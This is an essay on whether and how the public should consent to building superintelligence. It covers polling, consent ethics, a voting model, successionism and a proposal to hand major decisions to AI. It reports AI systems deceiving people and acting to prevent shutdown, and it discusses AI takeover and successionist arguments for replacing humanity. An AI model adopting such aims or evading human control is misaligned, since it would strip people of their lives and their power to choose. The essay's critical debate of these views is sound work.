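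Respondents first read a definition of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", along with examples. The main results come from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) and the Future of Life Institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

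| Position | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop superhuman AI, or develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 64% |
| Never develop it (part of the 64%) | 30% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 16% |
| Develop it "as quickly as possible" | 5% |
| Support "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI | 73% |
| Oppose strong regulation | 12% |
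| Support an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% |

For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error on a share *p* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 2,000 people, the margin is 2.1 points for the 64% figure, 1.9 for the 73% and 1.0 for the 5%. Bryson Gillette reports 2.2 points, the margin for a share of 50%.

The true margin is probably wider, because pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which adds error that Bryson Gillette's 2.2 points does not include. Two 2026 polls of likely voters report wider margins than the 3.1 points the formula gives for samples of their size. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports 4.2 points for 1,007 voters polled in June, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports 4.7 for 1,004 polled in February. If weighting had a similar effect on the 2025 poll, its margin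 would be 3.0 to 3.3 points. Even then, a clear majority of American adults would favour waiting or never building.

### How much the framing matters

The wording of the questions is a bigger source of doubt than the size of the sample. FLI wants a prohibition, so it had a stake in the answers, but the survey's introduction was fairly balanced. It mentioned both the enormous benefits that proponents expected and the extreme risks that critics warned of. Two-thirds of respondents thought that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and two-thirds thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to.

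The 64% is harder to interpret, because it combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with a slightly larger group who would allow it once it was shown to be safe. If a survey offers the option of waiting until something is known to be safe, few people would choose to build it sooner. Someone who expected proof of safety next year could give the same answer as someone who expected none for a century. The result also covers only the safety condition, so it doesn't measure how many Americans would also require public buy-in.

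FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He subtracted the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible" from the total, so his 95% includes people who were unsure and the roughly 11% who would leave development to normal business processes. The 5% also depends on how Bryson Gillette worded the question. When it asked about "unrestricted development" as a separate item, 39% of those who scored lowest on a quiz about AI were in favour. That group made up 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone were about 6% of all respondents.

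Answers to the separate items suggest that many people agreed with whatever sounded responsible. Since 73% supported slow development and 64% supported an immediate pause, at least 37% must have supported both. More people supported regulating AI like software than supported the pause, although software faces few rules in most industries.

FLI emphasizes its finding that people who know more about AI are more cautious. Among high scorers on the quiz, 72% opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. But respondents earned marks for believing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Those marks are defensible, since researchers have observed both in experiments, but people already frightened of AI would tend to score well. Self-described experts were more willing than average to go ahead with building it.

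*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, June 2026) reports a university survey from the same month, October 2025, that gives a very different impression. Of the 2,519 American adults questioned, only 26.5% agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits, while 49.5% disagreed. About 61% supported AI research. Respondents had just read a description that gave self-driving cars, photo apps and film recommendations as examples of AI, so the two surveys are compatible. Many Americans want AI research to continue but do not want superintelligence under present conditions.

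FLI believed its poll was the first large public survey specifically about such advanced systems. Whether it was depends on how strictly one reads "specifically", because the Center for the Governance of AI (2019) had surveyed 2,000 Americans in June 2018 about AI, including high-level machine intelligence.

All these surveys sampled Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. We can't infer the views of people in poorer countries from an American majority of any size, because those people might have more to gain from cheap medical advice and new drugs, or more to fear from a technology that foreign companies control.

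### The argument from consent

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI, complained that nobody developing these AI systems had asked humanity whether building them was acceptable. This complaint would be serious even if most people turned out to approve.

1. Building superintelligence now would expose everyone alive to a substantial risk of death.
2. It is wrong to expose people to a substantial risk of death without their agreement.
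3. The people building it do not have everyone's agreement.
4. Building it now is therefore wrong, even if nobody ends up dying.

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes the case with a story about a taxi. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, and he would have no right to jump despite your refusal.

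Häggström compares the driver to Altman deciding in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5. The story assumes that the probability of a crash is known, but nobody could calculate the probability that GPT-5 would cause a disaster. The benefits were greater than saving five minutes, but eight billion lives were at stake instead of four. The driver also asked the passengers first, while Altman did not ask the public. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and nobody died of it, but this doesn't show that the release carried no risk, since a jump with a 1% chance of a crash also usually ends safely.

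The journalist Samuel (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the Roman maxim behind the all-affected principle. Some people want a democratic debate before anyone sends messages to possible alien civilisations, because a hostile reply would endanger all of humanity. She thinks the same reasoning applies to superintelligent AI.

AI companies might answer that hundreds of millions of people have already consented by using their products, an objection Samuel considers under the heading "Our use is our consent". The objection is weak because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to let the company build a much more powerful successor, and in FLI's poll 44% of American adults had used AI minimally or never.

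The claim that the risk is substantial is the most disputed part of the argument. Häggström puts the risk well into double-digit percentages, and Hinton has said 10% to 20%. Other specialists think both estimates are far too high. The argument about consent doesn't require an agreed number, because the disagreement is itself a reason to ask the people exposed to the risk instead of leaving the estimate to companies that profit from a low one.

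### Ordinary life is dangerous too

A principle that forbade imposing any risk on others without their consent would rule out everyday activities. Anyone who drives to work might kill a pedestrian. Häggström points out that even crossing a street carries a minute chance of starting a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo did in 1914. He would not object to a new AI model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation.

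So there must be a threshold, but it is hard to decide where to put it. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people would kill 8,000 on average. Häggström takes that number seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, since decision theorists still disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI. His own is 2%, partly because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other dangers.

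A 2% threshold for each model would allow a much larger total risk. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them, since 0.98³⁵ is about 0.49. A limit would therefore have to apply to the whole programme of development.

The comparison with driving also fails because drivers are usually pedestrians at other times, so they share the risk they impose and benefit from the same roads. Legislatures set speed limits and can lower them, so the public has accepted the risks of traffic collectively, even though pedestrians never consented individually. The objection therefore defeats a rule that requires consent to every risk, but not the demand that the public authorise very large ones.

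### Eight billion vetoes

Requiring everyone's actual consent would give each person a veto, and the same rule would have stopped railways and electricity. Häggström takes this problem from Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, who thinks that "informed consent" requires at least a right to opt out. Nobody can opt out of living on the same planet as a superintelligence in the way a patient can refuse an operation.

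Häggström concludes that medical consent is the wrong model and asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent". He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it. This demand is much more workable, but it doesn't resolve the taxi passenger's complaint that the driver risked *her* life without *her* permission. She would still have that complaint if the other passengers outvoted her. Collective consent needs a further justification, such as the fairness of the vote or some protection for the people who lose it.

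### Waiting also has victims

A prohibition would leave people with incurable diseases to die of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that many living people could die because of long delays. Neither these people nor those who would welcome AI as humanity's replacement have agreed to wait. A critic could say that a decision not to build superintelligence should require consent if a decision to build it does.

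A company that builds superintelligence creates a danger, while a government that bans it withholds a benefit that nobody yet has. Most people think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to provide a benefit. A ban is also easier to reverse than the creation of superintelligence. But supporters cannot describe a ban as simply leaving everyone alone, because it stops people, by force if necessary, from doing something that might save lives, and it could cause deaths if an outlaw project went ahead with less care.

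Dean Ball, a critic of the Statement, fears that enforcing a worldwide ban might require a global body that nobody could check, which he thinks would be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. According to thezvi, others replied that states already prohibit dangerous technologies without such a body. Tegmark added that reformers rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". His analogy is a good defence of signing the Statement, but it doesn't answer Ball, because a ban on superintelligence, unlike child labour laws, can't succeed in one country while another ignores it.

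Public agreement is still needed even though waiting has drawbacks. Because of those drawbacks, the public should compare building superintelligence with the alternatives, each of which has its own risks, rather than just vote yes or no on building it.

### A formal model of collective consent

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which of several options a society should consent to. In their model, each voter ranks the options and accepts every option at or above a personal threshold. The output is the set of options society consents to, which may contain all of them or none. Somebody else then chooses from this set, much as an owner chooses what to build within limits set by a planning authority.

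The model has three grounds for blocking an option.

- **Too little support.** Too few voters accept it.
- **Harm to a minority.** A united group places it near the bottom of the list and does not accept it.
- **A clearly better alternative.** If there are options that everyone accepts, any option that somebody rejects drops out.

An approval threshold, such as 50%, ensures that enough people accept an option but doesn't protect minorities. Dong and colleagues add this protection by adapting the proportional veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. A group of *s* voters out of *n* can block an option if none of them accepts it and all of them prefer more than a share 1 − *s*/*n* of the options to it. The larger the group, the smaller that share has to be. This version gives minorities proportional protection but can let through options that almost nobody accepts.

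Their preferred rule, the approval-weighted veto core, compares the objectors with the option's supporters instead of the whole electorate. If *a* voters accept an option, and *s* voters who reject it all prefer a share *b* of the options to it, they block it when

*s*/*a* > 1 − *b*.

Dong and colleagues prove that every surviving option is accepted by at least half the voters, and that a united minority of *s* out of *n* voters can always exclude a share *s*/(*n* − *s*) of the options. For a tenth of the voters, this is about 11% of the options; for 30%, it is about 43%. With this much veto power, sometimes no option survives. Moulin showed that if a rule must always leave at least one option, the most it can guarantee such a minority is a veto over a share *s*/*n* of the options.

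Here is how the rule works with ten voters and three policies.

| Voters | Ranking, best first | Policies they accept |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Build now, build slowly, prohibit | Build now, build slowly |
| 2 | Prohibit, build slowly, build now | Prohibit, build slowly |
| 1 | Prohibit, build slowly, build now | Prohibit |

An ordinary majority vote would choose building now by seven to three, but the three opponents can block it under the approval-weighted rule. They prefer both other policies to it, so *b* is 2/3, and 3/7 (0.43) is more than the 1/3 they need. Prohibition fails because seven voters reject it and three accept it. Building slowly passes because its one opponent prefers only prohibition to it, and 1/9 is far below the 2/3 he would need. He could not block it even if the other two prohibitionists joined him, because 3/7 is also below 2/3.

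The rule therefore gives a minority some power without giving anyone a personal veto, which answers the objection about eight billion vetoes. However, it doesn't give the tenth voter what the consent argument promised him, because society can consent to building slowly without his agreement, even if he thinks it will kill him.

The result also depends on who writes the list of policies, because adding a terrible option can stop voters from blocking a bad one. Suppose someone adds a fourth policy, "build with no safety testing", which the three opponents rank last. They would then prefer only half the list to building now, and since 3/7 is less than 1/2, they could no longer block it. Dong and colleagues' remedy is a further test, the disapproval Smith set, which compares the surviving options in pairs and gives weight to whether voters accept them. Building slowly would then eliminate building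 now, because everyone who accepts building now also accepts building slowly.

Voters can manipulate the rule too. If the seven builders falsely said they rejected building slowly, every policy would fail and the default would stand. In 2026 that would mean companies carrying on, which would suit the builders. Under the Statement, the default would be prohibition, so the same lie would work against them. Dong and colleagues assume honest voters and leave strategic behaviour to future work.

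They tested their rules on real and simulated opinions about elections, AI answers to ethical questions, kidney allocation and self-driving cars. In 50 of 319 votes on AI answers, a simple majority threshold let through an answer that a minority should have been able to block. The approval-weighted rule never did this. These datasets show that majorities override intense minorities in practice, though none involved a potentially irreversible choice.

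### What "strong buy-in" could mean

The Statement does not define "strong public buy-in". A legislature that adopted its condition would have to turn the phrase into a rule.

Any test of public agreement would first have to define whose agreement counts. If Americans alone could lift the prohibition, a small fraction of humanity would authorise a risk to everyone else. A worldwide measure fits the consent argument better, but more than a billion people live under governments that punish dissent, and they might tell pollsters what their rulers want to hear. One compromise would require a majority both worldwide and in the developer's home country, with results from unfree countries reported separately.

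Much depends on how much support counts as strong buy-in. FLI described the 64% in its own poll as "a strong consensus". If 64% in favour were also enough for strong buy-in, more than a third of the population would face the risk without having agreed to it. A two-thirds threshold might be barely attainable, because 30% of American adults said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Unless some of them changed their minds, support could not exceed 70%, even if scientists proved it safe and everyone else came round, and a 75% threshold would amount to a permanent ban. One of thezvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met conditions like these.

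Neither FLI nor the AI companies should measure public buy-in. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the Statement, remembers hearing there that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence) so that people would let it be built. A rule requiring buy-in would give companies an even stronger reason to advertise and give campaigners a reason to frighten people. A national statistics office could let both sides object to the wording of the questions, publish them in advance, and use the same ones every time. It should ask them only after scientists have reached a consensus on safety, because about a third of Americans say their answer depends on it.

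The rule would also need to limit how often a poll could count. Suppose true support stays at 65%, just short of a two-thirds threshold. A random sample of 2,000 people would then pass the threshold by luck about 6% of the time. With a new poll every month for two years, the chance that at least one would pass is about 77%. If a single pass lifted the prohibition, its supporters would have to win every month and its opponents only once. A fall in public support after the system was running might also come too late to matter. A sensible rule would therefore require several consecutive passes over a year or more.

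## The movement that would accept AI replacing humanity

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. The movement is small, but some of its members work at AI companies. They reject the assumption, shared by most people who argue about prohibiting superintelligence, that humanity should survive. They think most people's wish for humanity to survive is a prejudice. If so, perhaps it should not count in decisions about AI. Critics might reply that anyone who would welcome human extinction should have no part in those decisions.

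### The Worthy Successor symposium

In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take humanity's place. The guests included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that help shape US AI policy, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that Carson was "in probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

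Faggella thinks consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compares it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he sees no reason to tie morality "eternally to 23 chromosomes". His podcast, The Trajectory, has devoted at least 23 episodes to posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

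His guests did not all want the same thing. A biologist hoped to merge people with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution, though he accepted that only a select group would make the transition. A researcher at a major AI company was content for no humans to survive. He reasoned that the human spirit would in some sense live on because AI systems learn from human writing.

Better-known figures have said similar things. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, compares AI systems to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He told an interviewer that he doesn't think there is "anything sacred about human DNA", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He said human extinction would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Guillaume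 Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, writes that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

It is hard to tell how common such views are. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a critic of Silicon Valley, thinks that few people hold them but that those few are "positioned in stations of great influence", according to Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. The philosopher Émile Torres, another critic, considers them widespread in the technology industry. Both are giving impressions, and people can attend a symposium without agreeing with it, as Carson did in New York. Vox's reporter could name only the keynote speakers, so readers cannot check which laboratory staff said what. Even a small number of people with these views could matter. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, the guest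 points out that very few people have the skills to build the most advanced AI, which gives their personal beliefs unusual weight in decisions that affect everyone.

### Three ways for humanity to disappear

A person who "accepts human extinction" might be accepting a massacre or merely a future in which people have different genes. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) distinguishes three meanings of the term. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. Final extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears forever and leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens if we leave successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

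Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, also distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which people disappear, from Being Extinct, the state afterwards. Someone who cares only about the process objects to the suffering and early deaths of about eight billion people, while someone who cares about both also regrets that future generations will never exist. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that those generations could include 500 trillion people if humanity lasted another 10 million years.

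The most alarming way AI could replace humanity is by violence. In a standard example, people tell an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it kills everyone because human bodies contain useful atoms. Torres notes that this would be normative extinction, since a universe of paperclips contains nothing of value, but not final extinction, because the AI would be our successor. Faggella would presumably regard it as a disaster too.

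Humanity could also die out voluntarily if people stopped having children. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants this to happen without any successor, for the sake of the natural world. A successionist could want the same process, but with AI systems living on afterwards. Nobody would have to die early. Nobody would need to win a vote either, because people would decide only whether to have children themselves. Those who disagreed could keep the species going by having children.

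Gradual change is the hardest route to classify. Torres describes a future in which people alter their genes, connect their brains to computers and stop ageing, until within a generation or two they are a new species. The remaining unaltered humans then die out. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes Altman as writing in 2017 that people could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away or "figure out what a successful merge looks like". In an interview he said he would love the extreme version of this merge, in which people upload their brains to the cloud.

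| Route | Who dies early? | Whose agreement does it need? | Torres's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | Everyone | Nobody's | Terminal, and normative if the AI lacks what matters |
| People stop having children | Nobody | Almost everyone young enough to have children | Terminal, and final if no successor remains |
| People change into a new species | Perhaps nobody | Each person who changes | Terminal once no unaltered humans remain |

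Uploading shows how hard it can be to tell the routes apart. Tech Policy Press' *Digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity* argues that a copy of a person's mind would not be that person, because if two copies of you existed and one died, you would be both alive and dead, which makes no sense. If this argument is right, people who destroyed their brains to upload themselves would die mistakenly believing they would survive, and we could hardly call their consent informed. If it is wrong, a ban on uploading would deny them a much longer life.

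Torres applies the term "pro-extinctionism" to any view that favours the disappearance of our species, whether or not something replaces it. An "extinction neutralist" is indifferent to our survival once posthumans exist. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres argues that the two views are essentially the same in practice, because posthumans would have good reason to get rid of people who used up their resources. This argument relies on a guess about how posthumans would behave. It also groups Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written at length about preventing extinction, with people who want our species gone, because he expects that our full potential would involve becoming "something beyond the humanity of today".

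The classification helps expose false agreement. Two people can both say they oppose extinction when one wants to keep *Homo sapiens* and the other wants to replace it. But when we ask who may decide, whether the species survives matters less than whether people die, or have to change, against their will. A woman whose great-grandchildren choose to alter their genes, for example, loses nothing comparable to what a murdered woman loses.

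### The case for ignoring people who want humanity to survive

In 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to letting digital minds take over. On the same grounds, a successionist can argue that a fair decision about the future should give no weight to people who prefer humans simply because they are human, just as a fair official gives no weight to residents who want to keep another race out of their street. According to Lanier, some AI researchers call the preference for humans a "reprehensible mind virus".

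The next step in the argument is that far more valuable beings could exist in our place. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do so "at a comparatively small cost to ourselves". One way might be to replace our species with artificial creatures that have better lives. Other writers emphasise numbers. By one of Nick Bostrom's estimates, planet-sized computers could support 10³⁸ digital people per century. If each counted as much as a person living now, even a 10⁻²⁸ chance of creating one century's worth of them would outweigh the lives of everyone on Earth.

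That calculation should make us suspicious of the argument, because it would override the interests of every living person, including successionists, whenever somebody could describe a project with a tiny chance of producing enough digital people. It also assumes that the digital people would be conscious. Torres describes a world that looks exactly like ours but in which nobody feels anything, and most of the technologists Torres criticises would agree that such a world is worthless. Since nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in AI, Faggella's own premise is a reason to keep humanity alive, because replacing us might end the only consciousness we know of.

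The comparison with racism fails for another reason. Opponents of racism want the law to protect people of every race equally. They don't think it would be acceptable to kill the members of one race to make room for a happier one. Rejecting speciesism might oblige us to treat conscious AI systems well, perhaps as well as we treat each other, but it wouldn't make it acceptable to kill humans. We also don't discriminate against digital people by declining to create them, unless beings that never exist can have a complaint, which philosophers disagree about.

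Successionists would discount the wishes of the people who would bear the loss. A judge has to withdraw from a case in which she has a personal stake, but a voter's stake gives her a claim to take part. The residents of a valley that an engineer wants to flood are biased in favour of their valley, and they should still have a say about the dam.

Humans also have a right not to be killed. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use her organs to save five others. The patient's right would be useless if it lapsed whenever somebody calculated that violating it would bring a larger benefit. Shiller's premise of a comparatively small sacrifice is much easier to accept when people freely choose to have no children than when an AI kills them.

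Finally, even if successionists had the correct theory of value, that wouldn't entitle them to decide for everyone. Sutton's condition was that humans were holding the universe back, and someone would have to judge whether they were. Estlund's objection to rule by those who know better applies with more force here, because reasonable people reject the theory and its supporters can't demonstrate it. Vox's article replies that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us". People who want to survive don't need to prove that theory, which is also disputed, because they aren't asking anyone else to die for it.

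They don't have to claim that humans are the best possible beings either. The essay *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* imagines a wonderful engineered forest, with trees that grow handholds for climbers and no biting insects. Its author would like such a forest to exist but wouldn't replace existing forests with it. Some philosophers think that humanity, too, has a value of its own beyond the happiness of future lives, according to Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*

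In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive control over humanity's future without human authorisation. People who oppose this have a strong claim to a say even if nobody would die, because humans would have to obey rulers they had never chosen and could not remove. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has suggested that unaltered "legacy humans" might live on among posthumans. Torres imagines them living in pens or as pets.

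These replies support people's right not to be killed or ruled without their agreement, but they don't support a right to have the species continue through other people's children.

### May a fair procedure exclude successionists?

The losers of an election accept the result partly because they can try again. If the winning option kills everyone, nobody is left to try again or to reconsider. A critic could conclude that people who vote for replacement are voting to abolish voting, and that a democratic procedure doesn't have to admit people who would use it for that purpose.

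Some democracies defend themselves in this way. Germany's Constitutional Court can ban parties that try to destroy the democratic order. In 2017 it found that a small far-right party, the NPD, had unconstitutional aims but declined to ban it because the party had no realistic prospect of achieving them. Even if the court had banned the party, its supporters would have kept their right to vote.

The critic's premise is true, and it supports refusing to put human extinction to a vote, but it doesn't support denying successionists the right to vote. Citizens don't have to hold particular opinions to vote. Republics let monarchists vote, as well as people who think nobody should. A successionist pays taxes, could lose her job to AI, and would die with everyone else if an AI company made a catastrophic mistake, so she has the same claim as other citizens to a say in the pace of AI development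 or the rules for auditors.

A test of opinion would also give great power to whoever wrote it. Torres places nearly all transhumanists, who want to use technology to transform the human species, between indifference to extinction and support for it. By that standard, an official could exclude Ord along with Faggella. The official might also exclude Altman, although he signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The official could then exclude people who think it is wrong to have children, most of whom reject violence.

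Excluding successionists probably wouldn't even work. Faggella's guests already regard their views as taboo, and a test would probably lead them to stop voicing them. A researcher who kept quiet would keep her job and her influence over the models, and the public could no longer argue with her. Successionists are also right about at least one thing, as Vox's article concedes: humans have never stopped changing, so somebody has to ask which changes we want.

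A state can still restrict what people do. In Palm Springs, California, a man bombed a fertility clinic, killing himself and injuring four others. The FBI called it terrorism driven by the belief that having children is wrong. A state can punish such an attack without punishing everyone who shares the belief. It can also deny a job to people who would not do it. A pacifist can vote but has no right to command the army. Likewise, someone who would be content for humanity to end has no right to run the office that decides whether an AI model is safe to release.

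### A voice for everyone, but no power to impose extinction

Both sides' arguments point towards a middle position. Everyone may speak, organise and vote, whatever they think about humanity's future, but no person, company or majority may impose extinction on people who have not agreed to it. In Miller's terms, successionists belong to the constituency, but killing everyone is outside the scope of what it may decide. Constitutions already work like this when they forbid a majority to enslave a minority.

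Successionists could reasonably complain that the middle position is rigged, since no number of votes could give them what they want. But the same limit protects them, because the majority may not kill successionists either. They would also remain free to hold symposiums, have no children, leave their money to research on machine consciousness and, if it becomes possible, alter their own bodies. The middle position rules out only violent replacement and any gradual change that people could not refuse.

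That last condition is harder to apply than it looks. If every employer required a brain implant, workers who could not earn a living without one would not be agreeing to it freely, even though nobody had forced them. A society that took the middle position seriously would therefore have to forbid killing people who declined to change and also keep life tolerable for them.

The middle position also leaves open how to treat risks of extinction. Almost nobody building AI intends to cause extinction, but a company may think that a 2% chance is worth taking. A rule against imposing extinction has to cover large risks of it too, or it would restrain only developers who intend that outcome. Like the demand for consent, the rule needs a threshold below which it allows risks. It should also cover permanent AI takeover, which, like extinction, would end people's power to choose again.

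### One hundred voters and two options

Suppose 100 people have to choose between continuing as a species and letting an AI replace them, which would kill them all. Five favour replacement and 95 oppose it. The table compares three rules they could use to decide.

| Rule | Votes needed for replacement | Result with 5 in favour | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 51 | Humanity continues | 0% |
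| Unanimity for irreversible acts | 100 | Humanity continues | 0% |
| Lottery weighted by support | 1 | A random draw decides | 5% |

Majority rule gives the answer almost everyone wants only because successionists are few. If 51 of the 100 came to favour replacement, the same rule would let them kill the other 49. The result also depends on who votes. If Faggella was right about his guests, a majority at the symposium would have voted against Carson and, in effect, against most of the people outside.

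The approval-weighted rule of Dong and colleagues does a little better. It blocks replacement when 95 people oppose it, and with only two options, 34 opponents would be enough if they were united. But if only five people wanted to live, they would be outvoted under this rule too, because it gives minorities power in proportion to their size, even when their lives are at stake.

Under the unanimity rule, an irreversible act needs everyone's agreement, and the default is to carry on. Any one of the 95 opponents can therefore block replacement, as Carson could have done at the symposium. The five successionists can't similarly veto humanity's survival, because surviving doesn't rule out a different choice later. The rule treats the two options unequally because of what they would do to people, not because of who supports them.

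The rule needs a narrow definition of "irreversible". Otherwise, a patient waiting for a cure could veto any delay in building AI, while someone else could veto building it quickly. A workable version would cover only acts that threaten to kill everyone or end everyone's power to choose. Even then, a vote of 100 to 0 would not be enough if the voters had children, because the children would die without having voted.

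In a weighted lottery, each person writes down an option, and the group adopts the one on a ballot drawn at random. Every option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. The method is attractive because nobody gains by misstating a preference and a permanent minority sometimes gets its way. If the 100 people used it every evening to choose a film, a group of five would get its choice about once in twenty evenings, which seems fair.

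The lottery is appalling when used to decide on extinction. It gives five people a 5% chance of killing all 100, five times the risk in Häggström's story about the taxi. The expected number of deaths is five, one for each vote in favour, but the deaths can't be limited to the people who voted that way. If all of humanity voted in the same proportions, the expected number of deaths would be 400 million. If the group held the lottery every year, its chance of surviving 14 years would be slightly less than even.

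Proportional methods are fair because they share something out. A party with 5% of the vote can have 5% of the seats in a parliament, or a minority can have 5% of a budget. When the thing itself can't be divided, as with a film, people can take turns choosing. Extinction can't be shared in either way. An AI can't replace 5% of humanity on the successionists' behalf and leave everyone else with the future they voted for, unless it replaces only the successionists. Taking turns fails because nobody would be left to choose after the successionists did. A lottery that gave the successionists a 5% chance wouldn't share the result either, since the winning side would get everything.

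A fair procedure could instead consider the successionists' two aims separately. They want new minds to exist, and some also want humans to disappear, but only the second aim requires anyone to die. The 95 could let the five use their own share of money and computing power to create digital minds, just as majorities let religious minorities build their own places of worship. This would be fair as long as the new minds stayed within that share. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that for a superintelligence, so for now the experiment would also endanger the other 95 voters, and the five would need their agreement before starting.

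## The proposal to hand the largest decisions to AI

Humanity could survive superintelligence but stop making its own largest decisions. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that this would be the best outcome, provided that the AI is good enough at moral reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought. The research organisation published it in June as a personal guest post. Adelstein calls the transfer of high-stakes decisions to AI a "handoff". In a footnote he sides with Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor", although his own proposal doesn't require anyone to die.

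### The case for handing over

He expects AI to surpass people in virtue, competence and speed. Evolution shaped humans without regard to morality, whereas developers can aim directly for honesty and compassion. He already suspects that he would prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough to hold the office. He thinks competence would matter for problems such as dividing up the resources of space without a wasteful race. Some threats might also require a faster response than any human could manage.

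One alternative is to keep humans in charge and give them AI advisers, but he thinks people would ignore the advice when it mattered most, just as many who conclude that eating meat is wrong still eat it. He thinks AI advisers would have helped past societies avoid some of their worst errors, but not all of them.

He also wants the AI to revise its values as it learns, instead of preserving ours, because he thinks nearly all the value of the future depends on moral questions that philosophers have not settled. For example, filling space with a vast number of people whose lives were barely worth living might create the best possible future according to a theory that adds up everyone's welfare, but it could be worse than an empty universe if a new life is good only above some higher level of welfare. If there are no moral truths to find, he would have the AI act on a compromise among the theories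 people would accept after reflection.

He guesses that a future guided by no moral theory would have less than a tenth of the value of such a compromise, which would itself have less than a tenth of the value of the best future. If he is right, carrying on as we are would lose more than 99% of the value the future could have. Nobody knows how to check either guess, and much of his argument depends on them.

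### Six conditions

He would wait until the AI met six conditions.

| Condition | What would count as meeting it |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, from its behaviour when it has the option to misbehave or from research into its internal workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | Genuine interest in moral truth, some views that people don't hold, and perhaps a survey in which philosophers rate it above the best humans |
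| No lock-in | Willingness to change its values in response to new evidence |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which he thinks current models lack |
| Intelligence | Enough ability for the decisions in question, and "immense cognitive superiority" before it takes most of them |
| Testing | A record of good decisions with lower stakes, such as running a company, and then a period in which humans decide in consultation with it |

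Philosophical aptitude is especially hard to verify. We can judge a chess program by whether it wins, but we have no set of known correct answers for ethics. Bentham's Bulldog accepts in a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable, and he does not claim that AI is guaranteed to find them. One possible check, mentioned in Forethought's summary of an interview with him, is to train AIs to reason in different ways and see whether they converge. Convergence would be encouraging, but systems trained on the same human writing could share the same mistakes. Looking for views that people don't hold doesn't help much either, since an AI with terrible moral judgment would also have many such views.

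The testing condition has a different weakness. A board can dismiss an AI that runs its company badly, so a good record there is weaker evidence of how the AI would behave once nobody could dismiss it.

### Trust and decisions

People hand over trust when they put an AI in a position to take control, so that their safety depends on its choosing not to. They hand over decisions when an AI in practice settles what happens, even if a human signs the order. A hospital that let an AI operate every drug pump while doctors chose every dose would have handed over trust but kept the decisions. A town council that always adopted the budget an AI recommended would have handed over the decisions, but if the AI could not move any money itself, the council could still change its mind at the next meeting.

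Courts have already tried to keep people in charge when they use software to make decisions. Rost recounts that in 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a program that predicts reoffending, provided its score did not determine the sentence. This safeguard works as long as judges can still form their own view. A president whose only information came from an AI's briefings could not do that, so she would be making decisions in name only.

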